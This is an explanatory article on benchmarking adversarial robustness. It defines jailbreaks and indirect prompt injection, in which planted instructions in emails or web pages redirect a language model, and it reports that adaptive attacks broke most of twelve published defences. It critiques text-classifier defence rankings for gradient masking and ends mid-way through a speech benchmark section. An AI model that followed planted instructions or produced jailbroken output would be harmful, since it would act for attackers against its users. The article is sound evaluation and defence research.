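# Shared benchmarks and defence blueprints for adversarial robustness in text and speech models

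## What a robustness benchmark measures in text and speech models

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs on inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail. In early work on spam filters, two research groups showed in 2004 that small changes to a message could get it past a simple classifier. In 2013 two other groups independently found an efficient way to build such inputs for neural networks, and researchers have since attacked speech recognition, language processing, video analysis and malware detection. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report on terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that results in this literature are "routinely incomparable" because the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

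A robustness benchmark is a fixed test that different people can run on different models and defences to compare the results. Separate communities built such tests for text classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models, and the tests measure different things.

### What failure means for each kind of model

A text classifier sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable reviews. It fails when an attacker rewords the text and the classifier changes its label, although a human reader would not. A speech recogniser turns speech into text. By adding a faint sound to a recording, an attacker can make the recogniser transcribe something the speaker did not say. The transcript may be garbage or a sentence the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that could produce any transcript the attacker wanted from a waveform that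 closely resembled the original. NIST calls both kinds of attack evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker changes the input to a trained model without interfering with its training.

Large language models write free text and are vulnerable to both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives a harmful answer it should have refused. NIST calls this goal misuse enablement. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in an injection, so the two need different tests. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) points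 out that NIST's report mostly classes jailbreaking as direct prompting by the user but in one place lists it as a form of indirect injection. It is therefore better for a benchmark to state the attacker's goal than to rely on either term.

An audio language model responds to speech, whereas a speech recogniser only transcribes it. An audio language model can get the words wrong, and it can also comply with a request it should refuse. There is little research on such models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks on, and vulnerabilities in, language models that accept more than one kind of input. Of these studies, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio.

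### What a benchmark has to fix

Two robustness scores are comparable only if their tests use the same task data, threat model, attack budget, attack procedure and rule for success.

The task data are the items before anyone attacks them, such as labelled reviews, recordings with reference transcripts, or a list of harmful requests. For a language model, they should also include harmless requests, because a system can be completely safe by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

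The threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, since without it no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. It also rules out unfair tests of the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack whose changes are small only under another measure may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

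The attack budget expresses the threat model's limits as numbers, such as the maximum number of words changed, the maximum noise level, or the maximum number of queries. The attack procedure is the method, including all its settings, used to search within those limits. People often confuse the two, which causes problems. For example, if the budget allows 10,000 queries but the attack stops after 200, it has tested only a small part of what the budget allows.

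The remaining part is the rule for success, which for a classifier is a comparison of two labels. For a language model, a judge has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, another model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for. That standard is what the tester wants to know about, such as an expert's verdict on whether the answer breaks a written policy.

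The rule must also specify how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model complies with any harmful request with probability 0.1 per attempt. One attempt per request gives an attack success rate of 10 per cent. If each request gets five independent attempts and one success is enough, the rate is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent, for the same model and the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates counted under different rules to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More data would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different quantities.

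### The worst case, and why an attack only bounds it

Ordinary accuracy is an average, and a few hundred sampled items estimate it well. Robustness concerns the worst input an attacker could find, which random sampling will almost always miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

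Write $B(x)$ for the set of all inputs into which the attacker may turn an original $x$ under the budget, and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows as the output of the model $f$ gets worse. The expected worst-case loss, in the form Carlini and colleagues use, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct output. For a speech recogniser $L$ might be the share of words it gets wrong. For a classifier $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the formula turns into robust accuracy on a test set of $N$ items:

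$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the label is right. The minimum means an item counts only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly.

Nobody can check every version. Take a review of 200 words, let the attacker replace twenty of them, and offer ten candidate replacements for each. That makes more than $10^{47}$ versions of one review. So testers run an attack: a procedure $A$ that searches $B(x)$ and returns one candidate, $A(x)$. Since the minimum over a set can never exceed the value at one of its members,

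$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The right-hand side is accuracy under attack, the figure that benchmarks report. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A weak attack leaves 70 correct and a strong one leaves 40, while the worst possible attack, which is unknown, would leave 25. Both results are measured correctly, but a developer who tried only the weak attack would publish 70. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, for image classifiers, that stronger attacks lower the reported figure and tighten the bound. Running several attacks and counting an item as robust only if it survives all of them tightens it further.

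A defence can therefore improve its score either by removing bad inputs from $B(x)$, which is real protection, or by making them harder for one particular search to find. Carlini and colleagues describe gradient masking, a common case of the latter. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, the slopes that show which small change hurts the output most. A defence that scrambles the gradients stops those attacks but leaves the bad inputs in $B(x)$. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the information another way, for instance by querying the model and watching its answers.

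Running known attacks at their default settings proves little about a new defence, because their designers tuned them against older ones. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial check. The tester builds a modified version of the defence that is vulnerable by construction and runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails there, its failure against the original defence is not evidence of robustness. Passing the check is less conclusive, since an attack that finds planted failures may still miss natural ones.

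Mathematical proof instead gives a lower bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer under random noise. For some test items, it can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. Such guarantees need a $B(x)$ with a simple mathematical form, which it does not have for jailbreaks.

The inequality also requires that the attack stay inside $B(x)$ and that the rule for success be right. If an edit changes what a review says and the classifier correctly changes its label, a careless benchmark records a failure, and its accuracy under attack may then fall below the true robust accuracy. A judge that counts every answer short of a refusal as harmful causes the same problem for a language model. Weak attacks overstate robustness while these counting errors understate it, so a published number affected by both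 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST distinguishes score-based black-box attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in its answers, from decision-based ones, where the attacker sees only the final label. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses matching levels for language models: full access, access to the scores of the possible next words or word fragments, and access to the generated text alone. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and may know the model's design but not its parameters. An attacker with no useful access can also build an attack on a substitute model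 and hope that it transfers to the real one.

Security researchers prefer to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker within the budget also withstands every black-box attacker within it, but the reverse is not true.

That is a statement about all possible attackers, but a benchmark runs only a few. Gradient methods with full access have been the strongest attacks available against image classifiers, but not against language models. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one gradually into another, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable enough that they generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Those methods need only black-box access, as do human experts, who routinely beat the automated attacks. A "white-box evaluation" of a language model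 may therefore be a weaker test than a thorough black-box one, because the label describes what the attacker was allowed to know, not how hard anyone tried. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of the twelve.

Attacks differ in aim as well. An untargeted attack wants any wrong output; a targeted attack wants one in particular. Jain and colleagues write the pair as

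$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta} L\big(F(X+\delta), Y_{\text{true}}\big), \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta} L\big(F(X+\delta), Y_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $F$ is the model, $X$ the input, $\delta$ the attacker's change to it, and $L$ the distance between the output and the one named. The untargeted attacker pushes the output away from the truth, and the targeted attacker pulls it towards a chosen goal. Every targeted success on a wrong label is also an untargeted success, so under one budget the best untargeted attack succeeds at least as often. With only two labels the difference disappears. With speech it is very large: ruining a transcript takes any errors at all, while making the recogniser write one given sentence takes the right words in the right order.

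Prompt injections are usually targeted, since the attacker wants a certain email sent or a certain file deleted. Jailbreaks are neither clearly targeted nor clearly untargeted, because the attacker wants a harmful answer to a particular request but would accept any of thousands of different texts.

### The basic scores

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 study of image classifiers, sets out the usual pair of scores for classifiers, and they carry over to text unchanged. Accuracy under attack divides the items still correct after the attack by all $N$ items. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) computes the attack success rate of an untargeted attack over a smaller group, the $M$ items that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with:

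$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{correct items that the attack turns wrong}}{M}.$$

Because the two scores have different denominators, they can give conflicting results for the same defence. In this invented example, both classifiers are tested on the same 200 reviews, and any review a classifier gets wrong at the start stays wrong.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
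| Turned wrong by the attack | 117 | 90 |
| Attack success rate | 117 / 180 = 65% | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | 63 / 200 = 31.5% | 60 / 200 = 30% |

The defence lowers the attack success rate but also slightly lowers accuracy under attack, because it causes more reviews to be misclassified than it protects from the attacker. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, so readers can't convert one score into the other when a paper reports only the attack success rate. Jailbreak evaluations normally have no clean accuracy to report, and the denominator of their attack success rate is the number of harmful requests tried.

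Both scores also apply only to a single budget, which is the size of the permitted change. A defence that leads under a small budget can trail under a larger one, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots both scores against the budget.

Speech recognisers need a score that gives partial credit. Word error rate (WER) is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of words in the reference transcript. Say the reference is "turn the heating off in the kitchen", seven words, and the recogniser writes "please turn the heating on in kitchen". It has inserted "please", put "on" for "off" and dropped a "the", so the WER is 3/7, or 43 per cent. The one substitution that reverses the command contributes no more than the lost article. WER can also exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser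 inserts enough words. In a targeted attack the tester can compute it against the attacker's sentence instead, and then a low value is bad news.

The WER also depends on how it is averaged. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report an attack that raised a recogniser's WER from 2.05 to 35.63 per cent, calculated over all the words in the test set. When they averaged the WERs of individual sentences instead, the same attack gave 49.6 per cent. Sentence averages give short and long utterances equal weight, so a few badly garbled short ones can raise the figure considerably.

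The loudness of the attack needs its own measure, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a common choice. Xie and colleagues define it for speech $x$ and added perturbation $\delta$ as

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2} \text{ decibels},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squared sample values, is the energy of the signal. They require at least 20 decibels. Setting the formula equal to 20 gives $\log_{10}$ of the ratio as 2 and the ratio itself as 100, so the perturbation has one hundredth of the speech's energy. Energy goes with the square of amplitude, and $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so its typical amplitude is one tenth of the speech's. At 40 decibels the fractions are one ten-thousandth and one hundredth. Higher means quieter.

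The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how much of the recording it covers. Xie and colleagues perturb a three-second window and compute the ratio over that window. If they computed it over a whole twelve-second recording of even loudness, the speech would have four times the energy and the perturbation would have the same energy, so 20 decibels would become 26.

### Why budgets do not convert

The size of a three-word change to a review can't be compared with that of noise added to speech at 20 decibels, because the limits on text and speech attacks serve different purposes.

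Carlini and colleagues explain that a limit on the size of a change rests on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the correct answer the same. That assumption is unreliable for text. Words are discrete, as Vassilev and colleagues stress, so a word cannot be partly substituted, and the attacked text still has to preserve the meaning of the original. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" flips the correct label, while swapping "film" for "movie" leaves it unchanged. Both are one-word edits, so a limit on the number of changed words cannot tell them apart. A text benchmark therefore needs a second check on meaning, which can itself make mistakes.

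Sound is continuous, so an attacker can make a perturbation as faint as the file format allows, and a faint one rarely changes what the speaker said. The limit therefore depends on what people can hear. Image researchers usually cap the largest change to any single pixel, but the same cap on audio samples is a poor measure of audibility. Xie and colleagues point out that a small perturbation by that measure may be plainly audible, while speech may completely mask a large one. SNR is a better measure because it tracks energy, but it ignores pitch and timing, which affect masking. Other researchers set their perturbation budgets with models of human hearing. Some speech benchmarks also weigh the recogniser's errors against the loss of audio quality.

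The requirement that an attack stay close to an original input does not apply to jailbreaks. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what counts as a failure. An image attack must stay close to its original because if it turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like, so a jailbreak prompt can be of any length and in any language, with no original to stay close to.

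Jain and colleagues nonetheless define the jailbreak objective with a separate limit on how much each kind of input can change. Both positions can be right, depending on the attacker. If the attacker hides a perturbation in a recording that an unsuspecting person will play to an assistant, a limit on loudness reflects the need for stealth. If the attacker is the user, there is nobody to hide from, and the limit only makes the model look safer than it is. An audio language model can face either attacker, so benchmark designers have to specify which one they are testing against.

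The remaining budget for jailbreaks is effort, measured in attempts, queries or computing time. These units apply to any attack, but the normal amounts differ widely. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used automated jailbreak method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of twenty tokens (words or word fragments). A shared cap of 1,000 queries would test the classifier seriously but stop the jailbreak attack before it completed its second step.

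## A defence benchmark for text classifiers and the attacks it runs

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares eight defences for text classifiers under one protocol. The previous benchmark of this kind, published by Li and colleagues in 2021, used two datasets and included no defence newer than 2020. Wang and Lin used six datasets. The task in SST2 and MR is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. In MRPC it is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense, with three options per question in SIQA and five in CSQA.

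The models are encoders, networks that turn a text into numbers, which a classifier uses to pick a label. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa have between 109 and 184 million parameters, and the newer BGE-M3 has 567 million. Wang and Lin left out language models that write text because two small ones had lower clean accuracy than the encoders in preliminary tests.

Three of the defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, are forms of adversarial training, which shifts the numerical vectors that represent the words in the direction that most worsens the model's performance, then trains the model on the shifted vectors. The other five discourage overconfidence. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Standard and adversarial label smoothing (SLS and ALS) train the model to give the right label a probability slightly below 100%. TTSO, which Raina and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises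 a parameter called the temperature during training, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant.

These are the results for DeBERTa on MR, in per cent. TextFooler and TextBugger are the two attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.71 | 9.94 | 34.24 |
| PGD | 89.21 | 5.35 | 30.11 |
| FreeLB | 91.18 | 8.63 | 34.80 |
| TAVAT | 90.90 | 10.60 | 38.37 |
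| Flooding-X | 91.37 | 6.66 | 35.46 |
| SLS | 90.62 | 17.45 | 45.31 |
| ALS | 89.96 | 17.92 | 46.53 |
| TTSO | 90.34 | 47.84 | 56.75 |
| TTSO++ | 90.24 | 49.44 | 57.22 |

TTSO++ has the highest accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations of four classification datasets, four models and two attacks. Its lead over the defences other than TTSO is smaller on SciTail, where it raises RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 42.80 to 53.23 per cent. TTSO++ multiplied RoBERTa's training time by only 1.1 on both SST2 and MRPC, while PGD multiplied it by 6.3 on SST2 and 10.2 on MRPC.

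### How a word-substitution search works

TextFooler and TextBugger both require the classifier's confidence as well as its label. They first find the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, then replace them one at a time. TextFooler uses words with similar vectors, which are mostly synonyms, while TextBugger introduces typos.

In an invented example, a classifier is 94 per cent confident that "a warm and funny film" is favourable. The attack ranks the words by removing each in turn and querying the classifier again. Confidence falls to 71 per cent without "warm", to 80 without "funny" and only to 93 without "film", so the attack starts with "warm". It tries replacing it with "cosy" (90 per cent), "mild" (62) and "tepid" (35). At 35 per cent the label flips and the attack stops, after one query for the original, five for the ranking and three for the replacements.

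If no candidate had flipped the label, the attack would have kept "tepid" as the most damaging candidate and moved on to "funny". This search is greedy and never goes back to try a different pair of words, so it can miss combinations that would have worked. Every step also depends on changes in the classifier's confidence, so a defence that disturbs those changes can stop the attack without improving the classifier.

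### Scores that disagree

Wang and Lin report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate, the average number of queries and the performance drop rate. The performance drop rate is

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

For a classifier, the performance drop rate is the same as the attack success rate, since both divide the accuracy lost under attack by the clean accuracy. For example, the accuracy of undefended BGE-M3 on SST2 falls from 93.36 to 6.59 per cent under TextFooler, which gives 92.94 per cent on both measures. The average performance drop rate that Wang and Lin use as a summary is therefore the mean of two attack success rates, and it has the same weakness, since a defence can improve it by losing clean accuracy.

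This happens on CSQA, where they attacked RoBERTa with TextFooler alone. The rows run from the highest accuracy under attack to the lowest.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSO++ | 58.94 | 50.89 | 13.65 | 12.88 |
| TTSO | 59.91 | 49.12 | 18.01 | 11.62 |
| TAVAT | 60.81 | 48.51 | 20.22 | 12.01 |
| None | 59.87 | 48.24 | 19.43 | 11.94 |
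| Flooding-X | 58.64 | 47.42 | 19.13 | 11.91 |
| ALS | 58.39 | 46.76 | 19.92 | 12.04 |

Compared with no defence, Flooding-X lowers both the attack success rate and accuracy under attack, while TAVAT raises both. On the full list of nine, TAVAT ranks fourth on accuracy under attack and last on attack success rate. TTSO ranks second on both measures but last on queries. ALS ranks last on accuracy under attack but ties for second on queries.

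Most of these gaps are tiny. CSQA's validation set has 1,221 questions, so a quarter of a percentage point is about three questions, and Wang and Lin report single values with no spread over repeated training runs. Only TTSO++'s first place is clear. For a user who wants correct answers while under attack, the most relevant figure is accuracy under attack, read alongside clean accuracy.

Query counts are harder to interpret. Wang and Lin treat a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to attack, but longer texts need more queries whatever the defence, and an attack also searches for longer when the model's confidence no longer guides it. On MRPC with BGE-M3, TTSO++ raises TextFooler's average from 152 to 385 queries. That rise could come from a more robust model or from the loss of that guidance.

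### Old attacks in a 2025 ranking

Wang and Lin ran both attacks with the default settings of TextAttack, a software library of published attacks on text models. They acknowledge that TextAttack includes only methods developed before 2021 and that OpenAttack, the other widely used library, includes none from after 2020. TextBugger dates from 2018 and TextFooler from 2019. Flooding-X, the label-smoothing work and TTSO appeared between 2022 and 2024, so their designers could test against both attacks during development.

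The benchmark thus ranks defences by how well they resist two familiar search-based attacks. This is a legitimate test, and a defence that fails it has little to recommend it. But each score is an upper bound on robustness, and the bound may be much looser for some defences than for others, so a stronger attack could change the ranking as well as lower the scores.

A defence trained on one attack may not protect against others. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, and tested it on tweets labelled by emotion. The training raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 8.32 to 29.45 per cent, but lowered it under two other attacks, from 5.77 to 4.68 per cent for TextFooler and from 11.80 to 9.33 per cent for PWWS. This defence would therefore rank far above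 an undefended model on a benchmark that ran only DeepWordBug, but slightly below it on one that ran only TextFooler.

Running two attacks helps, but averaging their results loses part of the benefit. TextFooler does more damage on the film reviews and TextBugger does more on SciTail, where undefended BERT keeps 44.45 per cent accuracy under TextFooler and 32.22 per cent under TextBugger. An attacker can try both, but Wang and Lin do not report the share of items still classified correctly under both.

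*RobustBench* (2020) goes further for image classifiers. It scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks so that new defences do not merely fit the standard set. A comparable benchmark for text classifiers would need a stronger standard set of attacks and a way to revise scores after publication. Someone would also need to check the attack code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unverified implementations of gradient-based attacks can bias results.

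### Substitutions that change the right answer

In the invented example, the attack replaced "warm" with "tepid". A human reader would have changed the label too, so this is not a valid attack.

Invalid examples are common. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) hired people to judge the output of three attacks. The judges accepted 25.5 per cent of the examples from an attack that picks replacements to suit the context, 20.0 per cent from a synonym attack and 31.5 per cent from a typo attack.

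The largest effort to remove such cases is AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to those tasks. They generated examples against three stand-in models and kept those that fooled all three. They then dropped word-level examples with more than 15 per cent of the words changed. Five people who had each scored at least 85 per cent on a training batch labelled each remaining example. The researchers kept an example only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

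About 10 per cent of successful attacks on SST-2 reviews remained after filtering. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.38 to 8.97 per cent, and TextBugger's fell from 88.08 to 8.85 per cent.

The AdvGLUE paper's own breakdown does not support the claim in its abstract that around 90 per cent of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80 per cent of the examples because they failed to fool the other stand-in models or changed too many words, and neither fault makes an example invalid. Of those left, 30 to 40 per cent failed because the annotators did not agree enough, and another 20 to 30 per cent because the label had changed. Human review therefore removed 50 to 70 per cent of the examples that reached it, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' result but still far too many for a score on unfiltered examples to be trusted.

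Human filtering limits AdvGLUE to a fixed set of 4,978 test examples, so it tests new models with inputs built to fool older ones. These inputs are still difficult. DeBERTa (large), which scored highest on AdvGLUE among the models tested, averages 60.86 there and 92.67 on ordinary GLUE. But a fixed set can't adapt to the weaknesses of the model being tested. Wang and Lin's live attacks can search for those weaknesses, but their paper describes no human check on the results. Invalid examples and weak search may therefore both distort their scores, the first by understating a model's robustness and the second by overstating it.

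Chen and colleagues identify three problems with existing practice. Testers rely on a single attack or a static dataset, which covers few of the ways a model can fail. They reuse settings and scores from papers written to win a contest between attack and defence, whether or not these suit someone who wants to know how a model will perform in use. They also filter out invalid examples with one fixed threshold, such as a minimum sentence similarity, which may reject a sentence with two typos that any reader would understand and accept a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

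Their alternative is RobTest, a toolkit with eight kinds of change, from typos to altered syntax. It tests each at several strengths and by default gives milder changes more weight, on the reasoning that they are more likely to be valid. It also reports both average accuracy over all the altered versions of a text, which is the better guide to performance with users who mistype, and worst-case accuracy, which is the better guide to performance against an attacker who can keep trying. The two can differ widely. One RoBERTa model with 95.3 per cent clean accuracy, tested with rule-based changes at a strength of 0.1, was right on 84.5 per cent of the altered versions on average but got every version right for only 13.5 per cent of the texts.

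### How overconfidence hides the signal

Fixing the validity problem would still leave gradient masking, and Raina and colleagues show how overconfidence produces it in text classifiers.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns these into probabilities. With logits $l_1, \dots, l_C$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

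Normally $T = 1$. A smaller value pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a larger one brings them closer together. Neither changes which class is most probable, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

With two classes, the predicted class's probability depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits, and equals $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. For example, if $g = 3$ for a review, removing one word might lower it to 2 and removing another might lower it to 2.8. At $T = 1$, confidence falls from 95.3 per cent to 88.1 per cent in the first case and 94.3 per cent in the second, so the attack replaces the first word before the second. At $T = 0.05$, the three values of $g/T$ are 60, 40 and 56, and all three probabilities are within $10^{-17}$ of 1. 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds them all to exactly 1, so the attack can't use them to rank the words.

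The classifier still assigns the same label to every text, so the same substitutions fool it as before and its true robustness is unchanged. Yet when Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa overconfident in this way, its accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82 to 54.35 per cent. They also compared how the attack ranked the words for the two versions of the model. The rank correlation averaged 0.29, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

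This can happen without a developer intending it. Raina and colleagues adapted to text a form of adversarial training called Danskin's Descent Direction, which had shown promise on images, and the resulting model's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54 per cent. They traced the effect to a step that rescales the gradients during training and leaves the model almost 100 per cent confident in every prediction. Adding this step to ordinary training produced much the same effect, whereas standard adversarial training without it did not.

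The remedy is to recalibrate the model before attacking it. The tester uses a set of labelled clean texts to find the single temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the labels. The attack then runs on the rescaled model, and the tester feeds the resulting texts to the original. Rescaling keeps the order of the classes, so any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, in per cent.

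| Model | As served | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| Same model, made overconfident | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| Training at temperature 200 | 56.62 | 26.83 |

Fitting the temperature to clean texts is not always enough. On a model that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident, it lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 32.18 to 31.52 per cent. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did most damage lowered it to 21.98 per cent. A transfer attack is not an adequate substitute either. Under TextFooler, the Danskin model still scored 52.47 per cent on texts that had fooled the ordinary model, a result that would have hidden nearly all of the problem.

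The last row of the table is the defence that Wang and Lin call TTSO. Training at a high temperature divides the logits by a large number, and the model compensates by pushing them further apart. Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gaps make labels harder to flip, and a gain of 9 points over ordinary training survives recalibration. But the same large logits make the model extremely overconfident when it is used at $T = 1$ after training. Without recalibration, the gain looks like 39 points, so about three quarters of it is illusory. Even the real gain does not appear on every dataset. On a set of news articles, raising the training temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46 to 23.50 per cent.

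### Whether TTSO++ passes the same check

TTSO++ replaces the fixed training temperature with

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Wang and Lin set $T_{\text{base}} = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. They describe the rule inconsistently, in one place as lowering the temperature for uncertain predictions and in another as raising it, and the formula raises it. The adjustment is also very small. With two classes, entropy in natural units cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ is therefore close to TTSO, and what goes for one probably goes for the other.

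Wang and Lin cite the illusion of robustness and credit both methods with counteracting it. But in the body of their paper, they report no test-time recalibration for any defence and don't state which temperature the models used under attack. If the models ran at temperature 10, their confidence may have been normal, but at 1 they met the conditions under which Raina and colleagues found most of the gain to be false.

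MR is the same dataset as Rotten Tomatoes, and both teams trained at temperature 10, so their results can be roughly compared. These are accuracies under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Model | Raina and colleagues, $T=1$ | Raina and colleagues, $T=10$ | Wang and Lin, no defence | Wang and Lin, TTSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01 | 25.88 | 3.94 | 35.27 |
| RoBERTa | 17.01 | 21.96 | 6.75 | 42.40 |
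| DeBERTa | 18.79 | 23.23 | 9.94 | 47.84 |

With recalibration, the higher training temperature adds four to five points, compared with 31 to 38 in Wang and Lin's results. We would expect this difference if much of Wang and Lin's gain came from a disrupted search, but it doesn't prove that explanation. Their undefended models did far worse under the same attack than Raina and colleagues' did, so the two set-ups differ in some way that matters, and training details could account for part of the gap.

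The missing control would take little work, since it only requires fitting one temperature per model on validation data and rerunning the two attacks, and Wang and Lin have published their code. All the defences would need it, because label smoothing and Flooding-X also act on confidence. The ranking could well change. If TTSO's gain on MR with DeBERTa shrank to five points, its accuracy under TextFooler would be about 15 per cent, below the 17.45 and 17.92 that the two versions of label smoothing reach, provided that label smoothing's gains held after recalibration.

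## Speech Robust Bench and the ranking of speech recognisers

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) compares more than twenty speech recognisers as their developers released them, with no defence added, whereas Wang and Lin compared defences on a few text classifiers. Most of the benchmark's 114 scenarios involve no attacker and test conditions such as background noise, echo, accents and sound effects. The same recognisers also face two adversarial attacks, so the results show whether models that handle noise well also resist deliberate attacks.

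### Ordinary noise and two attacks

The clean speech comes from LibriSpeech (English audiobooks), TEDLIUM (TED talks) and a set of Spanish audiobooks. Some of the difficult scenarios use real recordings of accented speakers, dinner parties and meetings. Shah and colleagues simulate the rest. They alter the clean recordings by adding noise or echo, filtering the sound, or changing its speed or pitch, mostly at four levels of severity, and they have a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts.

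Each scenario in Speech Robust Bench has a known source of difficulty, so researchers can trace a poor score to its cause. Nvidia's Canary topped Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, which uses everyday recordings, but came fifth on Speech Robust Bench for ordinary corruptions. Its results on individual scenarios showed that it was unusually sensitive to echo, real room acoustics and changes of speed and pitch.

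Both attacks are white-box. The utterance-specific attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to build a separate perturbation for each recording. At each step it computes how every audio sample affects the model's loss on the correct transcript and changes the perturbation slightly to raise that loss. If the perturbation is now too loud, the attack scales it back down. For a recording $x$, the limit on the perturbation $\delta$ is

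$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le 10^{-\text{SNR}/20}\, \lVert x \rVert_2,$$

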